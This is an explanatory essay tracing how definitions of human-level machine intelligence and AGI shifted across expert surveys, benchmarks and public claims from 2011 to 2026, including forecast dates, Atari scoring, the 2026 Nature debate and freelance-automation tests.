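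*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) uses the abbreviation HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence". Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a conference in January 2011 and collected 35 forms, from about 41 percent of those present. The form defined such a machine as one that could substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were 2050 for a 50 percent chance of HLMI and 2150 for a 90 percent chance. Two respondents thought it would never happen. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt" because the group was small and self-selected.

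Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents for a milestone that would mean human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was at most five years away. The answers included winning an Oxford Union-style debate, a complete computer emulation of a dog's brain, and an AI as good as human AI researchers. One respondent thought the milestone had already passed. Another wrote "Toddler AGI", which makes sense only if AGI can exist below the human level. But Sandberg and Bostrom switched to "AGI" in their headings and captions as if it meant the same as HLMI.

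In his next survey, Bostrom kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed "human-level" to "high-level". He and Müller used "high-level machine intelligence" in 2012 and 2013 for a machine that could do most human professions. The new definition was about jobs rather than cognitive tasks. They sent 549 invitations to four groups and received 170 replies, probably from slightly fewer than 170 people, because they counted a reply from someone in two groups once for each group.

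The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040, ten years earlier than in the 2011 poll, but this is weak evidence that experts had become more optimistic. "Most professions" is an easier condition than the 2011 poll's "virtually all cognitive tasks", and 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were committed to the goal. Among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 answered, the median was 2050. Müller and Bostrom's paper also appeared on a preprint server in August 2025, where readers could easily mistake its 2013 forecast for a new one.

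Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the next series of surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. She and her colleagues kept "high-level" but made the condition much harder to meet. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, leaving aside tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. A machine that only equaled people at everything would not qualify. In twelve years, the meaning of HLMI had changed from a machine that could substitute for people at nearly all mental work to one that could outdo them at all work.

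Journalists still turn HLMI back into the older phrase, "human-level". PYMNTS headlined its business news report on the journal version of the survey *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. This restores the word that Müller and Bostrom had dropped, although the milestone is now well above the human level. The 2047 forecast dates from October 2023, two years before the journal version came out.

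### 2047 or 2116

The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Some answered a question about HLMI, and others one about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Combined, the 1,714 answers on HLMI gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, and the 774 on full automation gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives these dates in both the preprint and the later journal version. The corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, and 2061 and 2136 in the 2016 survey.

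This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Adamczewski (2024) went back to the individual answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and showed that the gap is not a product of the statistics. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation.

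Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the people dating HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain most of the gap only if the others expected a disruption that would delay progress by decades, which is possible but seems unlikely. The preprint adds that respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Respondents may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although both definitions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption."

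Even people who study such forecasts closely can make that last mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written by such specialists, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", which respondents were told to ignore. Some busy respondents probably misread the definition too.

The order of the questions may have mattered even more. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing and mathematics or in the sciences, so they had a very hard job in mind when they reached the main question. Nothing similar preceded the question about "every task". Participants in the same survey expected HLMI in 24 years but expected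 machines to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, even though HLMI would include that task. The difference is small and different people answered the two questions, but it fits the idea that "every task" made respondents think of ordinary tasks rather than the hardest ones.

Wording affected even the answers about HLMI alone. Grace and colleagues asked half the participants how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and asked the other half how probable HLMI was within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years.

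Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question and merges the answers, which gives a median of 2073. His practical reason is that of the seven academic articles he found citing either date, six gave only the date for HLMI and none gave only the date for full automation. But if respondents took the two terms to mean different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. It is better to quote both dates with their definitions or, as Adamczewski also recommends, a range. His range runs from a 20 percent chance by 2048 to an 80 percent chance by 2103.

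### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports survey answers from April and May 2026, returns to the term AGI. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote instead describes it as beating the "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard.

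The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Their closeness to the 2023 survey's date of 2047 is mostly coincidence, because the definitions differ. The 2026 definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, and no single price limit or skill level connects it to the old one. The 2026 dates are also conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then dated that agreement on the assumption that it happens. The experts' median probability was 80 percent, so their answers imply roughly half that, a 40 percent chance, of agreement by 2050. The date by which the chance reaches 50 percent would be some years later.

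There is good reason to suspect that these dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar result from September 2025 for three standard AI tests. The errors were all underestimates, but errors over eighteen months do not show how far off a forecast for 2050 is. Someone may misjudge the next test score and still be right about how long the last few occupations will take to automate.

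The term HLMI is still used, often loosely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions a group of respondents who expected "HLMI-by-2030", and places the forecaster Eli Lifland outside it because his median date for AGI was about 2031. Lifland's own recent work uses a narrower milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They mean roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Like Muehlhauser's standard for people worried about losing control of AI, this milestone covers very few jobs, so machines could reach it while still unable to do most others.

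## Human-level scores, and whether human-level AI has arrived, 2015 to 2026

While survey definitions of HLMI were becoming more demanding, engineers were using "human-level" to mean only a good score on a particular test. The best-known case is "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", which a team at DeepMind published in *Nature* in February 2015. The team trained a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN, to play 49 video games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The program received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the set of possible moves, and learned by trial and error which moves earned points.

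### The tester behind the Atari score

A thousand points may be a triumph in one game and a poor result in another, so the team put every game on a common scale. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post by two members of the team, give the formula:

normalized score = 100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0, and a professional games tester scores 100. DQN scored above 75 in more than half of the 49 games, which the team considered comparable to the tester.

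That threshold is lower than it sounds. In Pong, a table-tennis game played to 21 points, the score is the margin of victory. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which uses human scores about a decade old, lists −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the professional. On those figures, a program reaches 75 percent if it wins by about six points on average, less than half the professional's margin.

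DQN was also less general than a single result for 49 games suggests. The method was fairly general, since the same design and settings worked for all the games, but it produced narrow AI. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

Later programs scored far higher, which showed how weak the human baseline was. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the human in this comparison had two hours of play. Some programs now average more than 10,000 percent of the human score but still fall well short of human world records, so whether they are above "human level" depends on which human is meant. For this reason, *GDI* (2021) calls claims of superhuman performance based on the usual baseline misleading.

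The percentages are also hard to compare between games, because they depend partly on each game's scoring rules. The program in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) scored 23,561 percent in Atlantis, a shooting game, but only 153 percent in Bowling. The highest possible score in Bowling is 300 points, which is about 201 percent on this scale.

A similar dispute arose over translation. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, because bilingual raters scored its sentences about as highly as human translations. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then had professional translators judge the same material. On accuracy, the translators had no clear preference between the human and machine versions of single sentences, but they preferred the human versions of whole articles. Raters who see only one sentence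 at a time cannot notice some errors, such as a company's name changing from one paragraph to the next.

Some scores have no human baseline. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. In the paper that introduced it in early 2025, Long Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent, with tools, in November 2026. This is a large improvement, but 74.2 is the percentage of questions answered correctly, not a percentage of what a person would score. The questions cover more disciplines than anyone masters, so an excellent chemist would get most of them wrong. Fable 5.2 is probably far above the human level if that means one person's score, but it may be below it if that means the combined score of the specialists who know each field. Neither comparison would show whether the model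 can do a chemist's job or learn an unfamiliar one.

### The claim in *Nature* and the replies

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence, in the sense of general intelligence. They started from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. They made this claim about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn mainly by predicting text and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

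As Erika Johnson explains in a University of California article, Chen and his colleagues held that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person achieves, or a humanlike way of thinking. They then considered three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where the model GPT-4.5 had convinced judges that it was human 73 percent of the time, more often than real people did. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they did not require because few humans achieve it. They judged that the best models had met the first two. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

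The argument depends on judging machines as people judge one another, by inferring understanding from what they say and do. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that how an answer was produced is also relevant evidence. In principle, a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible message could hold a conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. The example shows that behavior cannot define intelligence, but Chen's group needs only the weaker claim that behavior is good evidence of it. Maudlin's better point is that behavior is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine, because engineers have worked hard to make its output resemble a person's.

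*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, made a similar argument. People do not fully understand how the human mind produces behavior, but they know that an LLM works by statistically predicting text. Vannacci concluded that this principle explains the LLM's behavior without supposing intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, since its builders would always know its operating principle. A complete explanation of how neurons produce speech would also not make people less intelligent.

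In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected to the evidence itself. Developers increasingly train models on test questions or closely similar data, so a model that scores well may do worse under slightly different conditions. They also cited an experiment in which LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources. The LLMs often reached the same verdicts as people but were confident where people withheld judgment. In their view, AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and Chen's group had lowered the standard.

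Some of this criticism soon became outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the mathematical results of the time as isolated solutions that mostly recombined existing techniques. By September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was telling reporters that models were solving hundred-year-old problems. There was also new evidence on unfamiliar tasks from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments without instructions, where the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9 percent with software that kept its earlier reasoning available between moves.

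These results answer much of the complaint about novelty, but ARC-AGI-3 is still a benchmark, and planning a funeral involves more than working out a puzzle's hidden rules. The difference between the two scores also matters, because anyone comparing a model with people has to decide whether letting it keep its notes between moves is an unfair aid or something every human player does.

### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

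The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the question in this form because he does not think human intelligence is general. In the position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors argue that evolution made people good at the tasks their survival depended on, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive the tasks they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history. An ordinary computer can beat him easily, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess.

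Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it does not refute Chen's group, because a machine can match the range of human abilities whether or not that range counts as general.

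LeCun once accepted this distinction. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that one can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, "but not artificial general intelligence". The 2026 paper also rejects human ability as the goal, because that goal would leave out useful things that no person can do. It proposes instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability.

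One advantage of the new term is its focus on learning. Testers can measure how quickly a system learns a new task, whereas a list of tasks it can already do is never complete. But someone must still decide which tasks are "important", and that leaves about as much open as "human-level" does. The paper's main objection to existing definitions is that those based on human abilities or paid work are inconsistent, because they claim to be general and are not. This objection is weaker against "human-level AI". Nilsson, whom the paper cites, used that phrase, and his employment test does not require people to be general in LeCun's sense.

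### Ten abilities and the weakest one

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the human level specific by defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they adapted tests designed for people to cover ten broad abilities. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

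| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, such as last week's conversation or a user's standing corrections. Hendrycks and colleagues call their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" because they test for the skills of one educated person, not the combined skills of a workforce. They leave out physical abilities. The scores are old by the standards of the field, and their project page lists none for newer models.

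*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates this definition highly for specifying who the human is and using population norms. It adds that Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests for machines, and that anyone using the scores should disclose those choices. Equal weighting is one such choice. Two groups that graded every answer from a model identically would report different totals if one counted memory double.

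The method of combining the scores matters even more. A simple average, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, gives GPT-5 a score of 57. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero if any score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares a range of such averages, some of which penalize weaknesses heavily. It argues that general intelligence in people means adequate performance in every domain, and that a person with an extreme deficiency in one usually has serious trouble functioning.

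An old objection is that no system will be at the human level, because machines will be far above people in some abilities while below them in others. GPT-5's profile supports this objection. The usual reply is that "human-level" can describe a minimum. A learner must meet every requirement to pass a driving test, but may be much better at parking than the test requires. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term this way, since a system needs full marks in all ten abilities to score 100. Muehlhauser's list of occupations worked similarly.

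The reply succeeds, but the answer then depends on which abilities are required. One participant at Daily Nous compared an LLM's failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs the formation of new memories, and did not think such deficits rule out general intelligence. It would be harsh to deny general intelligence to a patient who still reasons and talks well, but also strange to say the patient has the memory of a well-educated adult or to expect the patient to manage a building project.

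This explains much of the disagreement between Chen's group and Hendrycks's. Chen asks whether a model has shown enough to deserve the description people readily give one another, while Hendrycks asks whether it lacks any ability that an educated adult normally has. A model with GPT-5's profile could meet Chen's standard and fail Hendrycks's, even if both are right about what it can do.

### Single tasks and whole projects

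The evidence for human-level AI in the economic sense depends heavily on how much of the work testers give the machine. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Tejal Patwardhan introduced GDPval, a set of well-defined assignments from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model equaled or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons.

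A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a much worse result for AI. It used 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural designs, animations, games and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI system received the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's original. They counted the work as a success only if it was at least as good as the original and a reasonable client would have accepted it as the commissioned work. The best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

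Mazeika and colleagues accept that GDPval showed models near human parity on certain tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web searches, but argue that the benchmark does not measure whether a machine can complete a whole project. Mistakes accumulate over a project. Suppose a client will reject a ten-step project if any step is wrong. A machine that gets each step right 83 percent of the time, with independent errors, will deliver an acceptable result only about 16 percent of the time.

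The two tests differ in the kind of work as well as the length of the jobs. The Remote Labor Index has far more audio, video and three-dimensional design, where models were weaker than in writing, so the two results don't show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

The gap has since narrowed. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent on the Remote Labor Index, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, but evaluators had finished only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the rest, its score would have been 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives its score as 15.8 percent, which corresponds to 38 projects. The next best model, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3 percent. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and later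 models, so the best current system may well score higher.

The human baseline in the Remote Labor Index is demanding because the index includes only projects that professionals had already completed successfully. A second freelancer given the same briefs would probably produce some work worse than the originals and score below 100 percent. A machine could therefore match a typical freelancer before it reached 100 percent.

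In another respect the test is easier than a freelancer's job, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. A machine never has to ask a client what an ambiguous brief means. Even a perfect score would not show that a machine could pass Nilsson's employment test, which requires both kinds of work.

### Announcements in the autumn of 2026

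OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters that he thought the model qualified as AGI, but left others to decide for themselves. Inland News Today's *OpenAI’s president claims AI is as capable as humans now* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* story, gives the company's definition of AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This differs from the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. A model might well be smarter than most people in conversation and still fail to complete most freelance projects. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither he nor Brockman named a definition or test.

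Hassabis disagreed about the date. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that he expected AGI in two to three years, sooner than his earlier estimate of three to five, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). He described AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the human level, emphasizing the word "general". He thought current models still did not reason consistently enough or come up with original ideas. Eleven years earlier, his team had used "human-level" for programs that each played a single Atari game.
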